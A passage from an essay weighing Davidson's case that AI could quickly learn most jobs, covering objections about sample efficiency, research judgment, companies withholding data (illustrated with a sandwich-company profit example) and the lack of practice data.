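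Davidson's argument depends on AI learning from far fewer examples than it does now. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that training needs many fewer examples than it did a few years ago. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. Davidson is also unsure how much has changed, but he sees other ways AI might learn from fewer examples. One is for a model to learn from what it reads while working, without changing its parameters, as GPT-6 Astra did with the record of the simulated button task.

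A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a related problem. Good researchers need only a few results to develop a sense of which ideas are promising, and they have to keep updating it as the field changes. If AI systems can't do this until they learn as efficiently as people, they may not be able to lead the research meant to make them learn that efficiently. People could make those judgments in the meantime, but then the early stages would go at a more human pace.

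Companies might also refuse to share their data. In Davidson's example, three sandwich companies split profits of $3 a year equally. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls something scarce and can take $4 of that. Each company therefore has a reason to hold out while the others sell. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is. He expects competition and exclusive contracts to overcome most refusals, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the acceleration in research.

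*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes the more basic objection that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. More efficient learning can't solve this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist. On this view, AI would become superhuman at most jobs only through slow and expensive use in the real world.

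Davidson's plan to record people at work answers part of this objection, since the recordings would create data about existing jobs. But a recording shows only what the worker did, not what would have happened if they had tried something else. It also can't show a model how to do a job better than anyone has done it. And four months of recordings contain no example of a decision whose result took a year to appear, even if a million people wear cameras. Old records could fill some of that gap where companies kept them. For new kinds of decisions, the AI would have to try something and wait for the result.
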